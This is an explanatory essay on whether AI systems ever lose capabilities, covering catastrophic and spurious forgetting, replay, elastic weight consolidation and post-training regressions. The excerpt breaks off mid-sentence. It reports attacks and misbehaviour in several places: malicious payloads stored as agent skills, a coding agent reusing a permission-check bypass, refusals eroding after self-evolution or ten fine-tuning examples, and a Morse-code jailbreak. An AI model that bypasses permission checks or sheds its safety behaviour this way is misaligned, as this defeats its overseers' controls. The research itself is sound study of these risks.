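# Counterexamples to the capability ratchet: forgetting, specialisation and deliberate capability removal

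## What the capability ratchet claims and what would count against it

The capability ratchet is the claim that AI systems which improve from one generation to the next gain capabilities and almost never lose them. It is named after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. If the claim is right, a dangerous capability that enters a line of AI systems stays there, and trying to remove it means working against the way such systems develop. But AI systems do lose abilities, sometimes by accident and sometimes because their developers deliberately removed them.

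A capability is a task that a system can perform with competent prompting and suitable tools, whether or not it is willing or permitted to do so. For example, a model that declines to write a phishing email but writes a good one when the user rephrases the request has the capability.

### Models, weights and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeating this calculation. The calculation uses a long list of numbers called weights, of which large models have many billions. A training program sets the weights. It shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's predicted next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, and many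 skills share the same ones, so a shift that helps with one task may make the model worse at another. Developers therefore save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can return to an earlier version.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of general text, picking up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that developers didn't set out to teach it. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though more computing power for the initial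 training still helps.

Developers also turn models into agents by wrapping them in software that supplies a memory, tools and a procedure for working through a job. A tool is code the model can call, for instance to read a file or send a message. Some of an agent's capabilities therefore lie outside the model's weights, in files that a person could open and delete.

### The argument for the ratchet

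Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the ratchet argument about agents that improve themselves in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They count an agent as self-evolving if some measure of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent itself decides when and what to change. This definition excludes AI companies' ordinary product lines, where people decide what to change and when. Extending the argument to successive commercial models requires the further assumption that the companies' choices select changes in much the same way.

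According to the capability ratchet argument, each round of improvement produces variants, and those that score better survive. More capable variants tend to score better, and no pressure favours a variant for being less capable. Survivors pass what they have directly to the next generation, including what they acquired from experience, which Lin and colleagues compare to the biologist Lamarck's theory that acquired traits are inherited. Dangerous tools, knowledge and permissions therefore stay in the lineage, the sequence of systems in which each is built from its predecessor or selected among its variants. They may also combine. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending email can leak private data, although nobody gave it a tool for that purpose.

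(Permissions are an odd item on that list. An administrator can withdraw a permission in a second, and the agent will still know how to do the work.)

The argument is most concrete for tools. Lin and colleagues write the growth of an agent's tool library as

$$T_{t+1} = \Phi(T_t, \tau_t, r_t),$$

where $T_t$ is the library at step $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did, and $r_t$ is the feedback it got. The update $\Phi$ consists of four operations: creating a tool, selecting one, refining one and reusing one. They give the name "capability monotonicity" to the pattern they expect, in which a dangerous tool that has once proved useful persists through all later generations. But none of the four operations deletes anything. With an update rule like that, a library that only grows is more or less what one would expect, and the interesting question is whether real systems have to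 work this way.

Their own case study suggests that design matters a great deal. They fed 40 malicious payloads to two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Hermes can turn its experience into executable skills without asking anyone, and all 40 payloads became skill files that way. OpenClaw queued all 40 for the user's approval. Neither assistant can revoke a capability it has evolved or roll back to an earlier version. This is good evidence that bad skills get in easily where nobody checks. It is weaker evidence for the ratchet, because the study counted stored payloads rather than skills that survived many generations of selection, and because developers could add the missing rollback.

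The premise about selection is also conditional. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) divide the process into variation, selection and inheritance, and ask what determines whether a change persists. They imagine two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses the trick without saving it, while the other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it and keeps using it. A model later trained on the second agent's work may learn the trick too. If the evaluator includes a security check, the trick never enters the skill library. So "nothing selects for less" applies to an evaluator that measures only task success. Lin and colleagues allow for this in the case of safety, since their prediction holds unless somebody includes safety in the measure of fitness.

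There is a further gap, and it seems to me the more important one for what follows... 

the absence of any pressure towards loss does not mean that no loss occurs. Training can damage a skill by accident, and selection will repair the damage only if the evaluator happens to test that skill. An ability that nobody measures is free to decay. (Biology, where cave fish have lost their eyes, is an obvious place to test the premise.)

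### The companion claim about safety

Lin and colleagues also claim that as dangerous capabilities accumulate through the ratchet, the constraints on them wear away. Selection tends to discard safety checks because they take time and block some actions. A tool that validates its input loses out to a faster tool that does not, and these small losses of safety add up over generations.

There is experimental evidence that an agent's safe behaviour can wear away. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of real software repairs and write down the strategies it learned, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without its notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights stayed the same throughout, so removing the notes should restore the refusals.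 In a different experiment, the agent changed its weights by training itself to operate a computer, and afterwards it no longer avoided phishing websites, a change that deleting a file will not reverse.

The two claims are in some tension. Checking a file for malicious code is a capability, so a lineage loses a capability if selection removes its checking tool. Lin and colleagues also describe memories of safety rules being permanently lost, and their examples of cascading failure include catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when a neural network learns something new. So by their own account, capabilities do disappear. This leaves a narrower claim, that capabilities tend to stay if they raise the measured score. A tool for sending data over the network probably raises it. Knowledge of how to make a toxin doesn't raise a coding agent's score, so its survival would need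 another explanation.

Gong and colleagues usefully distinguish forgetting from loss of safety. A model can forget how to do algebra without breaching any safety constraint, or stop refusing harmful requests without forgetting anything.

### "Never" and "almost never"

Let $C_t$ be the set of capabilities that a lineage has at generation $t$. The strict version of the ratchet is

$$C_t \subseteq C_{t+1} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

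In words, each generation can do everything the previous one could, so a capability, once acquired, is never lost. A single capability $c$ that belongs to $C_t$ but not to $C_{t+1}$, for some generation $t$, would refute this. Because performance comes in degrees, deciding whether a capability belongs to a set requires choosing a pass mark. A slip from 80% to 78% on a test should not count as a loss.

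Lin and colleagues use both strict and weaker language. The caption to their drawing of tool evolution has capabilities "acquired but never relinquished", while their main statement of the ratchet is that capabilities are "almost never voluntarily relinquished". One could write the weaker version as

$$P(c \notin C_{t+1} \mid c \in C_t) \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ some small number: a capability that is present now has at most a small chance of being absent in the next generation. A single counterexample leaves this untouched, just as one lottery winner does not refute the statement that tickets almost never win. Evidence against it would have to show that losses are frequent, or that they are common under conditions one can describe in advance. Lin and colleagues put no figure on "almost never", which makes the weak version hard to test. It also supports less than they draw from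 it. Small chances of loss compound, so "almost never" per generation does not give them a capability that persists indefinitely. The word "voluntarily" causes similar trouble, since an accidental loss is consistent with their sentence and still removes the capability.

The strict version does hold if a successor preserves what its predecessor could compute, a condition that *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes explicit. The theory compares systems by what they could compute in principle. Write $A \le_T B$ if a program that can consult $B$ can compute $A$, and let $\mathcal{C}(A)$ be everything computable with the help of $A$. Suppose a successor $B$ handles some task $D$ that was out of reach for $A$. If in addition $A \le_T B$, then $\mathcal{C}(A)$ lies inside $\mathcal{C}(B)$, and $B$ has strictly greater reach. The proof assumes this second condition,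 preservation. It doesn't follow from the first, because $B$ might have gained $D$ and lost something else. Some designs build preservation in. Gong and colleagues mention PowerPlay, an early self-improvement scheme that invents new problems while preserving its solutions to the ones it has already mastered. In designs without such a requirement, preservation has to be checked.

Tool libraries can shrink, but this does not clearly refute the strict version. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes an agent whose library grew to 22 skills, lost 14 in a single step, grew again to 18, lost 8, and finally settled at about 11. The system created some 63 skills over the whole run. It is unclear whether the agent lost any capability with the discarded skills, because it was making little use of them and the remaining 11 covered all seven categories of task.

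Researchers usually infer that an agent has improved because it has stored more material, its behaviour changes when it loads that material, and its scores rise. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) presents three cases in which all of these signs appear but no capability has formed. A shrinking library presumably does not establish that an agent has lost a capability, either.

Skill libraries show that selecting for performance can favour discarding skills. In *SkillForge* (2026), an agent retires skills that no longer help. The retirement records show that some once-useful skills had begun to interfere, mostly because they prescribed too rigid a procedure. The system beat the strongest comparable method by up to 7.8% in relative terms while keeping its library small. The experiments used one fairly small model and a single training run for each configuration, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

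### Where a capability can be lost

A report that "the capability is gone" may mean quite different things, depending on how widely one looks.

| Level | The capability is lost when | It may survive in |
|---|---|---|
| One model | no competent prompting or tooling gets the task out of this set of weights | an earlier checkpoint or a sister model |
| A lineage | the current member fails at the task and its successors go on failing | the developer's other lines of models |
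| A developer | the organisation has no model or checkpoint that performs the task, and no ready means of making one | other companies, or weights that anyone can download |
| The world | nobody has a system that performs it or the means to rebuild one | nowhere; somebody would have to develop it again |

Loss at a wide level implies loss at the narrower levels inside it, but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues' argument is about lineages, whereas the danger from a capability depends more on whether it survives anywhere in the world, because a person who wants to misuse it needs only one working copy. A real counterexample to the ratchet in a lineage may therefore protect nobody. A capability may also persist in the world for reasons unrelated to selection among agents, such as old copies on somebody's disk or a published method.

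### Three tests for an alleged loss

On a simple test, a model that has learned to refuse a request looks the same as one that cannot fulfil it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them, and warns that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. One success proves that a model has a capability, but many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The strength of a claim that a capability is absent therefore depends on how thoroughly testers tried to elicit it, with different phrasings, worked examples and suitable tools.

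Restoration effort is the data, computation and skill needed to bring a capability back to its former level. It can be as little as deleting a note or reloading a checkpoint, or as much as training a new model from the beginning. A useful comparison is to give the same training to a similar model that never had the capability. If the model that lost the capability relearns it far faster, the capability was latent, meaning that much of it was still in the weights although it had stopped showing in ordinary use. It also matters who is trying to restore the capability, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, while a customer who can only send it messages usually cannot.

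*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system designed to make some removed skills easier to restore than others. It retires a skill once the underlying model has absorbed it, and if the model later forgets, the resulting failures can prompt the system to write the skill again. The system permanently removes skills that lower the agent's success rate and rejects new candidates that resemble them. These skills are "harmful" in the sense that they hurt performance, not that they endanger people. The same filter could in principle keep dangerous skills out of the library, though the model might still be able to do the tasks unaided.

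A model's successor may relearn a lost task from fresh data, or it may carry on without it. Gong and colleagues, writing about the spread of unsafe behaviour, point out that a record of which system came from which shows only a possible route, and that confirming inheritance requires testing the descendants. They also want untested descendants kept separate from those that passed the test. Both rules apply equally to losses. Deleting something from one part of an agent may also leave its effects in another. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses "ratchet" for this separate problem, in which restoring an agent's old instruction file does not undo the memories it formed under the new one, or any training that drew on those memories. This claim concerns how hard changes are to reverse, and it could be true even if selection did not favour capability.

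### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model, Version 1, that translates English into Welsh, and judges accept 80 out of 100 of its translations. The company trains the model further on customer-service conversations in English and releases the result as Version 2. The judges accept 10 out of 100 translations from Version 2.

Version 2 produces bad Welsh rather than refusing to translate. When testers rephrase the request, add worked examples and attach a dictionary, its score rises only to 25, so the capability is absent at any sensible pass mark. An engineer then trains Version 2 on a thousand pairs of sentences, which takes an afternoon, and the score returns to 78. The same training brings a similar model that has never seen Welsh to only 15, so most of Version 2's skill was latent and could be restored with little training. The loss carries over to Version 3, which the company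 builds from Version 2 as it was before the retraining, and which scores 12. Version 4 starts from a new pre-training run on text that includes plenty of Welsh, and it scores 83.

The step from Version 1 to Version 2 refutes the strict version of the ratchet, but one such case doesn't refute the weak version. The lineage lost its Welsh and did not regain it, since Version 4 strictly starts a new lineage. Neither the company nor the world lost it, because the company had Version 1 on its disks the whole time. If the lost capability had been dangerous, a thief with a copy of Version 2's weights and the right thousand examples could have restored it in an afternoon.

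## Catastrophic forgetting: how new training overwrites old skills

In the Welsh example, the model lost a skill when the company trained it on unrelated English conversations. Real neural networks lose skills in the same way. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is probably the best-documented way for a capability to disappear by accident. It counts against the ratchet only to the extent that the skill is really gone, and experiments on language models suggest that the skill quite often remains.

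### How a step for one task changes another

Because skills share weights, training a model on a new task B can damage its performance on an older task A. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the weights important for A change to meet the objectives of B. The training data contain no examples of A, so training doesn't correct the model's errors on it.

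Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on the two tasks, numbers that measure how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient $g_B$ lists how fast $L_B$ rises as each weight increases. A training step for B therefore moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_B$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. For a small step, A's loss changes by about

$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B,$$

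where $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$, which describes how sharply A's loss curves around the current weights.

To first order, a gradient step on task B changes the loss on task A by minus the step size times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. Training on B therefore also improves A if the gradients point roughly the same way, which makes the product positive, but makes A worse if they point in opposite directions.

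Now suppose the model has already learned A as well as it can. Its weights sit at the bottom of a valley in $L_A$, where $g_A$ is zero, so the first-order term vanishes whatever B requires and only the curvature term remains. That term can't be negative at a minimum, so a step for B either leaves performance on A unchanged or makes it worse. The harm is least when the step runs along the flat floor of the valley and greater when it goes up the side.

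### A model with two weights

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A requires the output 2 for the input (1,1), and task B requires 0 for the input (1,0). The loss on each task is half the squared error. The model starts with weights (1,1), which solve A exactly.

The second entry of B's input is zero, so training on B alone never changes $w_2$. It pushes $w_1$ down to 0 and stops at (0,1), where A's output has fallen from 2 to 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step goes to (0.9,1). A's gradient was zero at the start, so the whole rise in A's loss, 0.005, comes from the curvature term. After that step, A's gradient is nonzero and conflicts with B's. The second step raises A's loss by another 0.013, of which 0.009 comes from the first-order term because of this conflict.

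Yet the weights (0,2) solve both tasks, so the model had the capacity for both. It lost A only because it trained on A and B one after the other.

| Training | Weights | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with A learned | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Then B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Then A alone | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Then B alone again | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
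| A and B together | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Alternating between the tasks also works eventually, because each return to B does half as much damage as the last. Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because training on B alone leads from (1,1) to (0,1) whatever the step size. The two-weight model therefore can't explain why the learning rate matters a great deal in language models.

### Early history and two remedies

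The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wider attention in 1989, when researchers were using neural networks as models of human memory. People seldom forget so abruptly, which cast doubt on the networks as a theory of the mind. By 1999, when Robert French published a review of catastrophic forgetting, the field was discussing it as a conflict between stability and plasticity. A lookup table is perfectly stable because each entry has its own place, but it learns nothing general from its entries. A network generalises because its skills share weights, but this sharing also means that learning a new skill can damage old ones.

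The obvious remedy is replay, which means mixing examples of the old task into the training data for the new one, as in the last row of the table. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an idealised model that divides its outputs between an old behaviour and a new one. In this model, the old behaviour vanishes at the optimum of supervised training on new data alone. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data consists of old samples, the old behaviour makes up exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of the outputs at the optimum.

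In real language models, a little replay seems to help more than that. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, training on one task after another without replay gave −13.93. Replaying the model's own outputs brought this to −0.65 with a 10% replay budget and −2.29 with a 1% budget.

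Developers can limit forgetting without having kept the old data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave an instruction-tuned Llama model only the marker that opens a text, and the model produced passages resembling its pre-training data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. Forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge almost disappeared. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for adapting an open model, Nemotron 3 Super. The team used the unmodified model to generate text covering the abilities it wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning, and mixed this text with some of the original post-training data.

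Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, works without old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that matter to A:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i})^2.$$

Here $\theta^{*}_A$ is the set of weights after learning A, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's outputs on A depend on weight $i$. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the penalty's effect as slower learning in the weights most relevant to earlier tasks, and compares this to how the brain consolidates connections between neurons.

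The penalty approximates the curvature term by keeping only the diagonal of the matrix. In the two-weight model, this leads to an unnecessary compromise between the tasks. Both weights have $F_i = 1$, and with $\lambda = 1$, training on B stops at (0.5,1), which gives 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B. A penalty that included the off-diagonal entries would lead to (0,2), because those entries represent how a rise in $w_2$ can make up for a fall in $w_1$. But for a model with a billion weights, the full matrix has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it.

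EWC still does well on small problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested it on images of handwritten digits with shuffled pixels or rotated shapes, in a replication that has the same title as the original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks trained with EWC forgot much less than networks given plain training, but learned the new tasks slightly less efficiently.

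### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Developers post-train language models in several rounds and can choose between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning, such as instruction tuning, uses answers that somebody else has written. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so researchers call it on-policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two in *RL's Razor*. They trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and measured forgetting on unrelated tests, which for the language model covered general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on the unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised tuning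 reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all when that task was mathematics.

Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a question $x$, with $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the tuned one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

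where the sum runs over possible answers $y$. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if answers that used to be common have become rare. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over questions from the new task and found that it predicted forgetting on the old ones. In a small test with images of digits and clothes, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse in the small test, at 34% to 58%, which is awkward for methods like EWC that penalise movement of the weights.

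Reinforcement learning tends to find nearby solutions because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model gives a correct answer P with probability 0.3, another correct answer Q with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Training that keeps its correct attempts and discards the others moves it to P with 0.75 and Q with 0.25. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92, and no other perfectly accurate distribution is closer. A set of demonstrations that always gives Q would also make the model perfectly accurate, at a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are simply right or wrong. (The proof uses the divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which in the digit test predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.)

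If closeness is what matters, supervised tuning on suitably close answers should preserve old skills as well as reinforcement learning does, and it did. In the digit test, the network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, it forgot less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning. When they instead used the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning, the supervised network matched that one. The researchers also tested two features of reinforcement learning separately, its use of the model's own attempts and its use of wrong answers as negative examples. A model trained only to imitate its own correct answers kept old skills about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning,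 while a model trained with another model's wrong answers as added negative examples forgot about as much as one given ordinary supervised tuning.

Some later work supports parts of this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a Qwen model of the same size, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits (groups of components that carry out particular computations) but learned the new task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models after reinforcement learning on a series of tasks. Forgetting returned with supervised tuning, and also when any other ingredient of the method was missing, so reinforcement learning alone did not prevent it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to show that entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because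 the model also fits the incidental style of each task's answers, which shifts its decisions about meaning.

### Two challenges from 2026

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that supervised tuning causes forgetting because the model trains on answers it didn't write. They repeated supervised-tuning experiments that had shown severe forgetting, changing only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each step). On the tool-use task, a gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old tests. When they trained a Llama model on general-knowledge questions, gentle supervised tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. The main findings held for a model twice as large.

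This shows that on-policy training isn't necessary for retention. It doesn't directly refute the *RL's Razor* experiments, because Shenfeld and colleagues also varied their settings and compared the best trade-offs, and Joshi and colleagues repeated experiments from other papers. Joshi and colleagues report an exception on questions from the American bar exam, where their best supervised setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on the old tests, while an on-policy method called self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the permitted loss was 3 points, the supervised gain fell to 7.3 and the on-policy gain to 18.5. On-policy methods seem to make retention easier, especially when the new task is far from what the model already does well, but careful supervised tuning often preserves old skills too.

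The other challenge concerns reinforcement learning itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that one study reporting little forgetting had used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pre-training data may have included similar material. They assembled five recent tasks that combine images with reasoning, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Models trained on these tasks in sequence with reinforcement learning forgot catastrophically.

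Common reinforcement-learning methods include a penalty on KL divergence, but they compute it on questions from the new task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments this penalty failed to reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. They argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old task, and they prove a bound for that case:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le R\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D},$$

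where $R$ is the largest possible difference in reward, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $D$ the average divergence per token on the old task. If answers run to 100 tokens and $D$ is 0.0002, the old score can change by at most a tenth of its range. For small changes in the weights, $D$ behaves like the loss in the two-weight example. Its first-order term is zero at the old solution, and its curvature is the Fisher matrix from which EWC takes its penalty.

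Whether divergence on the new task predicts forgetting should then depend on how similar the new task is to the old ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found mixed results that roughly fit this. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each comparison used only six models, so the evidence is weak, but it is enough to doubt that the rule in *RL's Razor* holds generally.

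### Spurious forgetting

All these studies measure forgetting as a fall in test scores. A score can fall because the model has lost the knowledge or because it no longer produces it in the form the test requires. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two causes.

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people (Task 0), and then on questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Within 150 training steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half, which covered different people.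 The retraining could teach the model how to answer such questions again, but it contained no information about the people in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of Task 1.

So the facts had survived almost intact while the ability to produce them on request had collapsed. The capability was latent, in the sense set out earlier. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they write performance as the sum of "task alignment" and underlying knowledge. A product would be more accurate, since a model with all the knowledge but no alignment scores close to nothing. When they mapped the losses around the starting point of Task 1, the two tasks pulled the weights in opposite directions, much as A and B did in the two-weight model after its first step.

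They found a similar effect outside the laboratory setting, in a Llama chat model. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Refusing depends on willingness rather than capability, but the quick recovery again suggests that the first ten examples had erased very little.

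The invented people also gave Zheng and colleagues a way to compare remedies:

| Method | Accuracy on old task (%) | Accuracy on new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Freezing the lowest layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

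EWC hardly helped, apparently because its importance scores did not single out the lowest layers of the network, where most of the damage began. Freezing those layers worked better, and replay worked best by a wide margin.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, confirm that much forgetting is of this kind and explain how it can happen. They again used invented biographies, training a model only on new people whose answers (cities, employers) came from one part of the range of possible answers. Recall of old facts with answers in the other part collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued, although the old facts never reappeared in the data. It then declined slowly and did not recover again.

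A stripped-down memory model reproduces all three phases. Each fact links a subject to an answer, and because the training data ask about all subjects in similar ways, the model's internal codes for them share a common component of strength $\alpha$. While the new facts are still unfamiliar, the errors on them have something in common too, namely that the answer should come from the favoured part of the range. An old fact's internal state $h$ then moves approximately as

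$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. No term in this equation depends on which old fact it is, so all of them shift together. The shift tilts every answer towards the favoured part and hides the old facts, but it leaves the differences between them in place. Language models also rescale their internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift crowds out whatever is particular to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, this crowding hurts the new facts as well, and training withdraws the shift. Meanwhile small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, and these produce the slow decline at the end.

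Two interventions support this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the outputs of their biography model, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly published language model, on real facts it could already recall. Training it on invented people with randomly assigned answers produced a collapse and then a recovery, but training it on real products and their manufacturers produced a collapse that never reversed, perhaps because the kind of product gives a clue to the maker, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They studied only one pre-trained model, and the memory model is deliberately extreme, so unaided recovery is likely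 to be weaker on ordinary data.

They also found that a higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. Some of the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues avoided with gentle settings may therefore have been reversible. Their results tend to support this, since most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write out an answer, while multiple-choice scores held up fairly well. They note that confirming this would require testing the same ability in both formats.

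(The idea is a good deal older than language models. Hermann Ebbinghaus was writing about memory in 1885, and psychologists have long distinguished what a person has stored from what the person can retrieve. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers found that small networks relearned forgotten material quickly, and that training on unrelated associations could sometimes bring it back.)

### What is really lost, and the price of keeping it

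In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the old task had fallen by about 80 points at the end of Task 1, and brief retraining recovered all but about 4 of them. That ratio may not hold for other models, because the facts were synthetic and the retraining used a large amount of old material. But together with Palit and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that a sudden collapse early in new training is mostly a loss of access, and that true loss builds up more slowly. A lineage could still lose a good deal this way over many rounds of training.

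True loss should be worst in models that are already full. The weights (0,2) in the two-weight model solved both tasks, but a network near its capacity may have no weights that solve both. Marek and colleagues trained two versions of a six-million-weight network on English, one with 20 tokens of text per weight and the other with about 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their English predictions. The first version learned Spanish and kept its English, while the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Some small commercial models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because a small model with long training is cheap to run. However, most of the networks in the study were tiny by commercial standards, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from size and training length without measuring it directly.

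Developers can prevent most forgetting when the network has room for both old and new skills, but the methods have drawbacks. Replay adds computation. A low learning rate needs proportionally more steps, freezing layers leaves less of the network free to learn, and on a task like the bar exam the model can lose most of the new skill it would otherwise have gained. Developers must also test the old skills, because Joshi and colleagues found that neither the new task's loss nor how far the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't.

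This complicates the ratchet argument's premise that selection never favours a less capable variant. A developer who picked the version with the best tool-use score in Joshi and colleagues' experiment would have gained one point and lost nine. Selecting only on the newest task can favour the model that has forgotten more, and the same risk applies to agents that retrain themselves. The ratchet holds in such a lineage only if someone spends resources on preserving older skills.

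An untested ability isn't necessarily at risk. Joshi and colleagues found that most old skills rose and fell together across their training runs, so checking three of nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine. A developer who protects the skills on a test list will probably protect many others by accident, including some that nobody would choose to keep. Category scores are averages, however, and can hide losses on individual questions. The likelihood that forgetting is spurious is also a problem when the capability is dangerous, because brief retraining may bring it back.

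## Regressions after post-training: what new versions do worse

A model's average test score can rise during post-training even as it starts to miss questions it used to get right, so developers who track average scores can overlook serious forgetting.

### How an average hides losses

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly before an update and 82 afterwards. The developer reports a gain of two points. The individual answers might look like this:

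| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

If a model loses 8 correct answers and gains 10 after further training, its total score rises by 2 even though it has forgotten 8 answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count changes on single questions. They count a change from right to wrong (a 1→0 transition) as forgetting, and a change from wrong to right (a 0→1 transition) as backward transfer, meaning that later training improved the model's performance on older material. They do this because facts are not interchangeable; remembering one American president, for example, does not make up for forgetting another.

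Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so some transitions are only luck. A model may guess correctly before the update and wrongly after it, without having known the answer either time. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, the share that the model got right by luck is

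$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

With four options, a random guess is wrong three times as often as it is right. A model with 20 wrong answers should therefore have about 6.7 lucky ones, and it really knew about 73.3 of its 80. The expected share of accidental 1→0 transitions is then

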